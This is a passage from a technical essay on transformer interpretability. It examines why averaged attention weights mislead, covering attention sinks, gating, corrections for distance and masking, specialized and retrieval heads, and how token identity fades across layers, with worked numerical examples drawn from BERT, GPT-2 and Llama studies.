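In the larger model, the attention weight overstates the first token's contribution by a factor of five, and length accounts for nearly all of that correction. *Contribution Weights* describes direction as reducing the first token's share further in all models, but in the smaller Llama it raises the share from 0.147 to 0.243, so using length alone would understate the token's contribution there. The weights exaggerate the first token's role in both models, which extends the results on BERT to the kind of model now in common use. But this finding concerns one extreme token and is little evidence of the size of the error for a pair like "are" and "keys".

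Length also doesn't measure how later parts of the model use the content. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head reads only a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. A short vector can decide the prediction if it lies in a direction that later parts of the model read, even when a longer one has no effect because nothing later reads the directions it lies in.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) shows how misleading attention weights can be. BERT was given sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with the verb masked, so that only the cue word "pictures" determined whether "do" or "does" was correct. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have been using the cue. Attention weights identified the cue word worse than random scores did, while the lengths of the weighted value vectors did much better. But when the length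 calculation also included the residual stream and normalization, the scores made it look as if BERT did not use the cue at all. Part of that drop is probably arithmetic, because the masked position itself then takes most of the score and leaves less for the cue.

The method proposed there sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the direction of the layer's final output changes. That output includes the feed-forward part, which the length-based scores leave out. By this measure, the cue word again stood out in every layer. A contribution that looks negligible beside the residual stream can therefore strongly affect the layer's output once the feed-forward part has processed it.

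## Tokens that attract attention without being related to anything

In Llama models, the first token of a text can receive most of the attention while supplying little of the content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink by this mismatch rather than by high attention alone. Typical sinks are the first token, markers between passages, punctuation and words with little meaning. An average over heads counts the weight on a sink like any other weight, so the highest score in a row may pair a word with an unrelated token.

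### Where unused attention goes

Because softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing, but it can leave the residual stream almost unchanged by attending mostly to a token with a small transformed value vector. For example, suppose a head copies content only from apostrophes, and the model has read a start marker and the words "The keys to the cabinet", which contain no apostrophe. If the five words each get a score of 0 and the start marker gets a score of 4, the marker receives a weight of 0.92 and each word about 0.017. If the transformed value vector has a length of 0.1 for the marker and 2 for each word, the head's output has a length of at most 0.26. Without the marker, each word would get a weight of 0.2 and the output could be as long as 2.

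*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head of this type in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model. The head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Among the tokens plotted, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink to solve one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at one marked position and zero everywhere else. At an unmarked position, a head could give an ordinary word substantial weight only if that word's transformed vector were close to zero, but computing the average at the marked position requires the same vector intact. The weight therefore has to go to a token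 without content, which in this task is the start marker. A one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention there at every unmarked position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. If the weights don't have to sum to 1, a model can solve the task with no attention on the start marker.

### The separator in BERT

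Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that BERT uses its separator token in this way. They ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. The separator received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. It occurs twice in each passage, so an even spread of attention over 128 tokens would give it about 1.6%.

Clark and colleagues found that heads with a recognizable function attend to the separator when that function doesn't apply. In one layer-8 head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The researchers doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other positions to read, because heads at the separator's own position put over 90% of their attention on the two separators and so collect almost nothing from the words.

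They then computed the gradient of BERT's error on hidden words with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the error. For attention to the separator, the gradients became very small from layer 5 onward, which is also where the attention itself became large. Small changes in attention to the separator therefore hardly affect BERT's predictions. The check doesn't cover large changes, such as removing the separator.

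### The first token in later models

In models that write text, large changes do matter. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run models on very long texts by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is choosing. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had these results:

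| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model depends on having tokens in those first positions, but it hardly matters which ones. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token dominates in every layer above the bottom two. Discarding that token removes a very large term from the softmax denominator, so the weights on the remaining tokens rise sharply. Xiao and colleagues think the first tokens become sinks because every later position can attend to them, which makes them the easiest to train as sinks.

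Barbero and colleagues trained small models with and without a fixed start marker to test the effect of removing the sink. When every training text began with the marker, deleting it afterwards raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 and cut the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 91% to almost zero. Some of the increase in loss may come from giving the model an input unlike anything in its training. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink and did equally well with or without the marker.

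The sink has a function, and removing it can severely degrade a model's performance. But that function can't be to link the marker's meaning to the meaning of a later word. Under the causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so a start marker has the same vector in every text. A head that attends to the marker can vary how much of a fixed vector it adds, but that vector doesn't depend on the words that follow.

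### When sinks arise

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues trained dozens of small Llama-style models and counted the heads with an attention sink, meaning an average weight above 0.3 on the first token. In their standard setup, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. They also tested finished models, including Llama-3-8B, where 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens, which form no meaningful text. When the input was a single repeated token, the figure was zero, because every position then has the same vector as the first and the attention spreads out.

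Their most informative experiments changed the attention formula. When they gave every head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero, 73% of heads used it as their sink and none used the first token, with no loss of performance. When they replaced the zero vector with a fixed vector of large enough magnitude, the heads almost stopped using the key and some went back to the first token. A good sink must therefore add little to the head's output, or at least something the model can easily cancel.

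They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight that doesn't depend on the others. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink, and the loss was slightly lower than with softmax. Forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought sinks back in 30% of heads. This is the strongest evidence that this constraint causes sinks, since the two sigmoid models differ only in normalization. At 1 billion parameters, the version without normalization had almost no sinks and a loss of 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax, so a language model whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can do without sinks with only a small increase in loss.

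### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues ask why so many idle heads would be useful to a model. Every attention layer mixes the vectors of different positions, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to distinguish. A head that attends to a sink mixes very little. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how much the vectors at other positions changed. When they removed the start marker, the change spread much further.

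If this account is right, longer texts and larger models should need stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths and found essentially no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads gave the start marker an average weight above 0.8 in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

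Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found that sinks grew with model size in only one of the five families they examined. Their threshold of 0.3 may explain the difference, at least for Llama, because almost every head in Llama-3-8B already passes it, which leaves little room for growth. Three models from one family are weak evidence about the effect of size, but the results on text length are more convincing because they come from controlled training runs. The account also fits the softmax explanation, which covers how a head can stay idle but not why so many heads would.

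### Recent work on causes and remedies

Several papers from 2026 trace how attention sinks form. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) studies models that normalize each vector before each layer. In these models, a few early feed-forward blocks produce very large entries in the vectors of certain tokens. Normalization then makes these vectors nearly identical, so their keys barely change from prompt to prompt. Any head whose queries point towards that shared key direction has a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2, the first token's vector suddenly grows in the same layer in which the sink appears.

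*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes GPT-2's sink to a different mechanism with three parts: a learned constant in the queries, the way the first feed-forward layer processes the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models lack at least one of these parts and still have sinks, so no single mechanism explains them all.

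One remedy is a gate, a learned multiplier on the head's output that can shrink it to nearly zero. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the most effective version cuts the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that a head with a gate doesn't need a sink.

Gates remove the large weights on the start marker that distort averaged attention, but they also make idle heads harder to detect. In an ordinary model, an analyst can tell that a head is idle when it puts a weight of 0.95 on the start marker. In a gated model, an idle head can put 0.7 on "keys" while its gate shuts off the output, and the attention weights look the same as if the gate were open. The analyst would have to multiply the weights by the gate or measure the output directly.

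Another remedy, which some recent open models use, adds a learned constant $s_h$ to the softmax denominator of each head:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\exp(s_h) + \sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

As *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) notes, the constant behaves like an imaginary token that absorbs attention but supplies no content. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than 1, and an idle head has small weights on all of them. The constant suits averaging better than a gate does, because the weights still reflect how active the head is.

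### What sinks do to an average

If 78% of the heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model give the start marker more than 0.8 of their attention, the marker's average over all heads is at least 0.62. All other tokens share at most 0.38. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, they get less than 0.0004 each on average, so differences between ordinary words are tiny compared with the marker's score.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across a striking case of this distortion. They picked random positions in Wikipedia texts and averaged the attention to the token a fixed distance back, over all layers and heads. The average fell steeply with distance, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens. (The figures at 100 for the last two models follow from the percentage changes they report.)

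| Mean weight on the token | 5 back | 95 back | 100 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0184 | 0.0017 | 0.0156 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.0110 | 0.0014 | 0.0403 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.0113 | 0.0022 | 0.0291 |

On average, LLaMA gives almost four times as much attention to the token 100 places back as to the one 5 places back, but this doesn't mean it relates the more distant tokens more strongly. Dangal and Shakya attribute the jump to their sampling, because the target at that distance was sometimes the start of the text, and they excluded the distance from their analysis. If the start of the text receives a weight of 0.6 and other tokens at that distance receive 0.0014, it only has to be the target in about 6.5% of the sampled pairs to produce LLaMA's average at 100 places.

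### Distance and the mask

The steady fall in attention at shorter distances is also partly unrelated to meaning. Dangal and Shakya point out that a fixed total of attention has to cover more tokens as the text grows, so some decline is arithmetic. At 80 tokens back, the mean weights are between 0.0011 and 0.0021, well below the 0.0125 that an even spread over 80 tokens would give, because nearby tokens and sinks receive more than an even share.

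Some heads routinely attend by position. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half their attention on the previous token and five that did so on the next one. Averaged over all 144 heads, the first four alone add at least 4 × 0.5 / 144, or 0.014, to the weight between each token and the one before it. That is nearly twice the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over a 128-token text.

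Attention sinks and distance affect comparisons within one row. The causal mask biases column totals towards early tokens, but it doesn't affect comparisons within a row, because every source being compared is visible to the same receiving position.

### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is to drop the sinks. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies of attention exclude special tokens and look only at attention between words. The analyst has to identify the sinks first, which is easy for a start marker but harder for a comma that is a sink in some heads. The rule that Su and colleagues describe flags a token if the total attention it receives is more than some large multiple of the average total, such as 1,000 times. Since every row of attention weights sums to 1, the average total is always 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the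 text. A factor of 1,000 therefore can't flag anything in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

In some models, sinks can be identified by the token alone. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that in NLLB-200, a translation model, the sinks are language tags and punctuation marks, wherever they occur. It recommends filtering them out before analyzing the weights.

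Dropping a sink also assumes that it carries no useful content. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies image models, distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that pass the same useful content to many positions. The two look identical in the attention weights. Measuring the length of the weighted vectors is safer because it lowers a sink's score only when its content is small.

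After dropping a sink, analysts often rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. Whether they do this before or after averaging can reverse the result, as in this invented example with one idle head and one active head:

| Weights on | Start marker | keys | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle head | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Active head | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.305 | 0.165 |
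| Marker dropped from the mean, then rescaled | – | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Marker dropped and weights rescaled in each head, then averaged | – | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Rescaling each head before averaging gives the idle head as much influence on the average as the active one, although only 0.04 of its attention went to words. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned sink constant has the same effect as multiplying all of a head's ordinary weights by one number between 0 and 1, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A sink token has the same effect on the weights on the words, multiplying them here by 0.04 in the idle head and 0.90 in the active one. These numbers measure how active each head is, and rescaling head by head discards this information. It is better to rescale after averaging, or not at all. Clark and colleagues ignored BERT's special tokens when they looked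 for the most-attended word in single heads, where this problem doesn't arise.

Another correction is to average the weight for each position, or each distance, over many unrelated texts and subtract the result. This assumes that the bias is the same in every text. Ran-Milo reproduces an example of a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to varied tokens in computer code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text. Suppose the first token takes 0.9 of that head's attention in prose and 0.3 in code. If the baseline came from prose, the other tokens in a piece of code would share 0.7 of the attention instead of the expected 0.1, and many unrelated pairs would score above the baseline. Chen and colleagues avoid this by measuring the baseline on the same documents with an empty query, but this assumes that the bias doesn't depend on the query.

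Subtracting an average for distance can also remove real relations, because related words tend to be close together. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used, a particle, such as "up" in "give up", came immediately after its verb in 91% of cases. A head that links particles to their verbs will therefore look much like a head that attends to the previous word, and the subtraction lowers the weights of both.

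To correct for the mask, Gu and colleagues divide the total attention a token receives by the number of positions that can attend to it. In the earlier three-token example with evenly spread attention, this changes the totals from 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33 to 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33. Early tokens still score higher because the first rows divide their attention among fewer tokens. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens visible in its row before averaging removes this remaining bias, and all three tokens then score 1. But this treats an even spread as neutral, which is wrong for any model with a sink. A first token that receives 0.6 of the attention in every row would score 60 in row 100 and 600 in row 1,000, so an analyst has to deal with the sinks before correcting for the mask.

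## What averaging over heads keeps and loses

Even when no sink distorts the weights, an average over heads can hide the one head that links two tokens. Suppose a model with 144 heads processes a text of 100 tokens. At a verb, one head puts a weight of 0.9 on the verb's grammatical subject, while the other 143 give every token 0.01. The subject's average is (0.9 + 143 × 0.01) / 144, or 0.016, compared with about 0.010 for any other token. If ten of the other heads put 0.5 on the previous word instead, that word averages 0.044, almost three times as much as the subject.

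One head can add at most 1/144, or 0.007, to an average. This amount stands out more in longer texts, where each token's even share is smaller. With 1,000 tokens, the average weight on the subject is seven times the background, instead of 1.6 times. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues could rank documents in long prompts by attention summed over all heads. But the average weight on the previous word is 0.036, five times that on the subject, so heads that attend by position are still a problem in longer texts.

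Averaging reduces noise. If the weights that the other heads give a token varied independently by about 0.02, their average would vary by less than 0.002, and the subject's lead of 0.006 would stand out. But heads are not independent. Clark and colleagues compared the attention of every pair of heads in BERT and found that heads in the same layer are often similar, so their deviations can add up instead of cancelling.

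The premise also has to hold for content. Let $c^{(h)}_j$ be the transformed value vector that head $h$ copies from source $j$, and let bars mark averages over the $H$ heads of one layer. Together, the heads copy

$$\sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij} c^{(h)}_j = H \bar{A}_{ij}\, \bar{c}_j + \sum_h \left(A^{(h)}_{ij} - \bar{A}_{ij}\right)\left(c^{(h)}_j - \bar{c}_j\right)$$

The average weight determines only the first term. The second depends on whether the heads with the highest weights also copy unusual content. Suppose one head would copy (4, 0) from "keys" and another would copy nothing. If their weights on "keys" are 0.9 and 0.1, the two heads together contribute (3.6, 0). If the weights are swapped, they contribute (0.4, 0), a ninth as much, although the average weight is still 0.5. How much averaging loses therefore depends on how specialized the heads are.

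### What single heads do

Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a simple classifier. For every word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of Wall Street Journal text, and with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

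| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Particle and verb ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner and noun ("the keys") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and noun modifying it ("car keys") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Different heads were best at different relations, and no head did well on all of them. For subjects, the best head was only 13 points above the baseline. That head attends from the subject to the verb, so an analyst looking in the verb's row would miss the relation. Another head was fairly good at coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

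The best of 144 heads could score well partly by luck. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on the larger version of BERT, with 384 heads, and on a copy with random weights. The best trained head found 60.7% of subject relations and 86.4% of object relations, but the best random head found only 16.8% and 12.9%, so luck in selection can't explain the result. For adjectives and their nouns, however, the best trained head scored only 84.0%, not far above the 78.7% from always picking the word at a fixed distance.

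Htut and colleagues also tried to recover whole parse trees, which show how the words in a sentence depend on one another. For each head, they found the tree whose links had the highest total attention weight. The best trees were only slightly more accurate than a baseline that links neighbouring words in a chain, even though their method, unlike the baseline, was given the correct root of each tree. They conclude that some heads specialize in particular relations, but no head parses whole sentences. They also warn that attention weights may reveal little of the grammar that BERT has learned.

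GPT-2 has specialized heads too. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) studied its smallest version, which has 144 heads, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of the total. One head gave 43% of its remaining attention to nouns, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. For 13 of 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than double the mean share.

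They also measured how much of each head's attention falls on grammatically related words. The highest share, 42%, belonged to a head that attends to the previous token and whose pattern barely changes with the text. It scored this high because 42% of neighbouring tokens are related. An average dominated by such heads could match the grammar fairly well even if no head tracked grammar.

Another head in GPT-2's last layer attends from the end of a long noun phrase to its main noun. In a sentence about "the *prospects* of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", it attends from "Germany" to "prospects". Such a head could help a model choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by bringing information about the main noun to the position where the model predicts the verb. Vig and Belinkov suggest that this is the head's purpose, but they found it by looking for sentences with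 strong attention and didn't test its effect on the verb. If it is the only head of its kind, it can add at most 0.007 to the average.

### Heads that matter and heads that don't

A plain average also counts all heads equally, although some matter far more to the output than others. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested this on English-to-Russian translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points from about 30. On film subtitles, the model lost 0.25 points with just four encoder heads left.

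The last heads to be pruned were mostly specialized. Some attended to a neighbouring word, others to a word in a particular grammatical relation, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Voita and colleagues criticize earlier work for averaging over heads, or taking the maximum, because both methods ignore differences in importance between heads and hide what each one does. In their English-to-Russian model, 79% of the terms in a plain average over encoder heads would come from heads that the model can do without.

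The removed heads may still have contributed to the original model. The encoder kept learning during pruning, so the remaining heads could take over some of their work. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words did begin to track grammatical relations. The experiment is strong evidence that the task needs few heads, but weaker evidence about what each head contributed before pruning.

Models that write text have heads that copy information from distant parts of the prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) calls them retrieval heads and finds them by hiding a short sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model about it. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head retrieves a token if the model writes that token while the head gives its highest weight to the same token in the prompt. A head that retrieves seven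 of the hidden sentence's ten tokens scores 0.7. A model trained further for chat or longer texts still uses the same retrieval heads as the original.

This test finds only heads that copy text word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead scores each head by the attention from a question's tokens to the passage with the answer. According to *DySCO* (2026), researchers typically keep the top 1 to 2% of heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 10 to 20. If 15 heads put 0.6 of their attention on the right passage and the others put almost none there, the passage's average over all heads is only about 0.009. A start marker that gets most of the attention in most heads would have a far higher average.

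*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads that retrieve information change as the model writes, so a fixed list of retrieval heads is not enough either. Ablating the heads in use at a given step severely damaged performance, and the usual fixed set could not replace them. An average over a whole answer can therefore combine heads that were each important only briefly, at different moments.

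### Attending to a relation without using it

A head may track a relation without helping the model use it. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) tested this with pronouns in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*. To translate "it" into German, a model must choose "er", "sie" or "es" to match the gender of the German noun the pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly each head attended from the pronoun to the noun it refers to, in both the English text and the translation. They then set that weight to 0.01 or 0.99 and checked whether the model still preferred the correct translation.

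In the smaller of the two translation systems, reducing one head's attention weight to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and raising it to 0.99 increased accuracy by more than 5. This weight was on the position where the model had predicted the noun, one place before the noun itself, so an analyst who looked up the weight between the pronoun and the noun would have checked the wrong position.

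Other heads attended to the relation without any visible effect. In the larger system, NLLB-200, only one encoder head attended strongly from the English pronoun to its noun when the model translated into German, and changing its weight made no difference. For French, several encoder heads did, but none affected accuracy. One decoder head hardly attended to the noun when the model translated into German, but forcing it to do so raised accuracy by about 3 points.

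An average includes the weights of the ineffective heads but barely reflects the head that could have helped. These results don't prove that the ineffective heads are useless. Mąka and colleagues suggest that they may serve other tasks. A second head might also do the same work, so changing either one alone would have little effect. Forcing a weight to 0.99 also takes nearly all of the head's attention away from everything else.

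### Why a head attends

Even when we know which head links two tokens, we don't necessarily know what kind of link it is. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out that a high weight can reflect a grammatical relation, similar words, or two expressions for the same thing. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for investigating the reasons directly. It shows how a head behaves across ordinary text and breaks down its attention score into pairs of features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to a recognizable property, such as "this token is 1" or "this line ends in a certain sound".

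In Claude Haiku 3.5, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme. The attention weight links "gleam" to the line break but doesn't show the rhyme. The strongest pair of features matched the vowel sound at the end of one line with a line break that followed the same sound, and the head then copied information about the line break. It works like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, except that it matches sounds instead of identical tokens.

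A single head can also have several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues examined one that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring line length. It attends from one line break to the previous one, from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three functions. So even without averaging, a weight from this head could reflect any of the three, and the analyst would need to look at the tokens or features to tell which.

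A high weight can even mean that two items don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. Its query for a country pointed away from the keys of that country's own cities and was nearly unrelated to the keys of other cities. An analyst who assumed that high weights indicate a close connection would get this relation backwards, and averaging would combine this head's weights with those from heads that do attend to matching items.

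The same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. Luger and colleagues describe this head as only partly understood. These case studies show that a weight can be high for reasons that can't be seen from the two tokens or the average, but they don't show how common this is, because the heads were chosen for looking interesting.

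### Relations spread over several heads

Reading heads one at a time also has a weakness, because a single head may cover only part of a relation. The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reports that many heads sometimes have the same function, but that information about one type of grammatical relation is often split across many heads. For example, in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020) found one head that links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away and another that links them over longer distances, as between "stable" and "economy" in "a stable, green economy".

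They therefore averaged the weights of up to four heads for each relation and direction. They started with the most accurate head and added another only if it improved the average's accuracy on annotated sentences. The table compares the best single head with the average of the selected heads, in percent.

| What the weights should recover | Best single head | Mean of up to four heads |
|---|---|---|
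| Determiner to noun | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| Verb to subject | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| Noun to a noun that modifies it | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Whole trees (one set of heads per direction) | 36.0 | 51.2 |

Pooling added only 2 points for determiners, where a single head was already accurate, but more than 13 points for subjects. For whole trees, the best single heads did about as well as linking each word to the next in a chain (35.5%), while the pooled heads did much better. This is the best evidence here for averaging, because the method takes a plain mean within each set of heads. But the method needs sentences annotated by people to choose the heads, and its choice didn't work equally well for every language. In a multilingual version of BERT, the pooled trees for Turkish and Korean were less accurate than a chain.

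In these examples, an analyst could recognize what each head does on its own. Relations that no single head shows clearly, a case researchers call attention superposition, would be harder to identify. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence of this from a small transformer. Several heads in its second layer had the same average pattern but behaved differently on individual texts, and none gave the correct token more than about 0.8 of its attention on average. Sharpening one head's attention while leaving the others active often made the model worse. The heads therefore seem to depend on one another's exact weights, which an average over heads or texts would hide.

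*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a larger set of learned units, each meant to have one function. About 25% of these units were spread across several of the original heads. This result depends partly on how the method divides the layer, so it doesn't prove that the original model uses the same units.

In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention functions were spread across several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They want an example that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) comes closer. It divides a model's parameters into components that can span several heads, and reports that in attention layers they usually do. One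 of its three examples is attention to the previous token, which single heads in BERT and GPT-2 can perform alone. That example may therefore not meet the standard in *HeadVis*, even if the model in the October paper does spread the work over several heads.

### Mean, maximum or one head

The 100-token example shows how much the choice of summary matters. In this version, one head still attends to the subject and ten still attend to the previous word, but ten more heads each put a weight of 0.2 on a name earlier in the text.

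| Source token | Mean of all heads | Maximum | Subject head alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.016 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Previous word | 0.044 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Name | 0.023 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Any other token | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The mean ranks the subject third, below a word that scores high only because of its position, but it does detect the name, which no head attends to strongly. The maximum finds the subject, but only because the heads that attend to the previous word give it a weight of at most 0.5. In the translation models of Voita and colleagues, the highest weight averaged above 0.8 for every head that attended by position, so the maximum would often pick out a neighbouring word. The maximum can also miss important heads, such as the most important one in the first layer, which attended to rare words but usually spread its attention too widely to have a high maximum. A model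 with more heads is also more likely to have one that gives an irrelevant token a high weight.

A single head gives the clearest evidence if the analyst already knows which head tracks the relation and the relation isn't spread over several heads. Otherwise, averaging a few heads selected for the same relation is better, as the results on parse trees show. With annotated examples, the analyst can also train a model to learn a separate weight for each head. Without annotations, reporting the weights of all heads, or at least how many exceed some threshold, is safer than reporting only their mean. A mean of 0.016 over 144 heads could come from one head at 0.9 and the rest at about 0.01, or from every head at 0.016, and the number of heads above the threshold would distinguish the two cases.

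The plain mean shows how much total attention a set of heads gives a token, and it reasonably summarizes heads that have the same function. Within a layer, it can also measure how much content the heads copy from each token, provided that the average copied vector is about equally long for all the tokens compared. This works if the heads copy nearly the same vector from a token, or if their weights are unrelated to what they copy. In specialized heads, the weights tend to be related to what is copied, because a head that attends to subjects may also copy something particular about them.

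Comparing two texts can remove some of the distortion. If they have the same length and differ in only one word, subtracting one average from the other cancels the contribution of heads that attend purely by position. A change in the subject head is then easier to see, although it is still divided by 144. But if one head's weight rises by 0.4 and another's falls by 0.4, the changes cancel, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Averaging over layers also adds a problem, because heads in different layers read different vectors from the same position.

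## Following attention through the layers

After the first layer, each position holds information from other tokens as well as its own. An average over layers still combines a weight on "cabinet" in layer 8 with one in layer 1 as if both concerned the same word. Brunner and colleagues list summing attention over layers among the practices that assume, without justification, that a position keeps its token's identity. They tested this assumption on BERT.

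### How much of a token its position keeps

They first tried to recover each token from the vector at its position. They ran BERT on 408 short texts of 26 to 92 tokens and, for each layer, trained a linear map from that layer's vectors back to the original token vectors. A token counted as recovered if the mapped vector was closer to the token's original vector than to any other in the same text. In the last layer, the map recovered 93% of tokens. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens in the last two layers, so later layers still encode the token but in a different form.

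The 93% result is weaker support for the premise than it seems, because the map only had to choose among the tokens of one text, and even a faint trace could be enough for that. To measure how strong the trace is, Brunner and colleagues computed how much the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input token, then divided each response by the total over all tokens.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
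|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After the last layer, other tokens together account for almost 90% of the response at a position. The position's own token still has well above an even share, which would be 1.7% in this text of 58 tokens. Most of the other tokens' influence comes from close neighbours, although distant tokens gain influence in deeper layers.

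These small shares can be reconciled with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that about 81% of the vector after the attention part of one BERT layer comes from the position itself, because the vector a position carries into layer 8 is already a mixture of tokens. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* makes this objection to the 81%. If each of 12 layers kept 81% of the previous vector, only $0.81^{12}$, or 8%, of the final vector would come from the position's original input. That is close to 10.7%, but the match is rough because one measure uses vector lengths and the other uses gradients.

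The premise therefore holds well in the first three layers. In the last two, a position's own token is still the largest single contributor at 70% of positions, but many other tokens also contribute, so a head that attends to such a position may be using information from any of them.

### Attention in two steps

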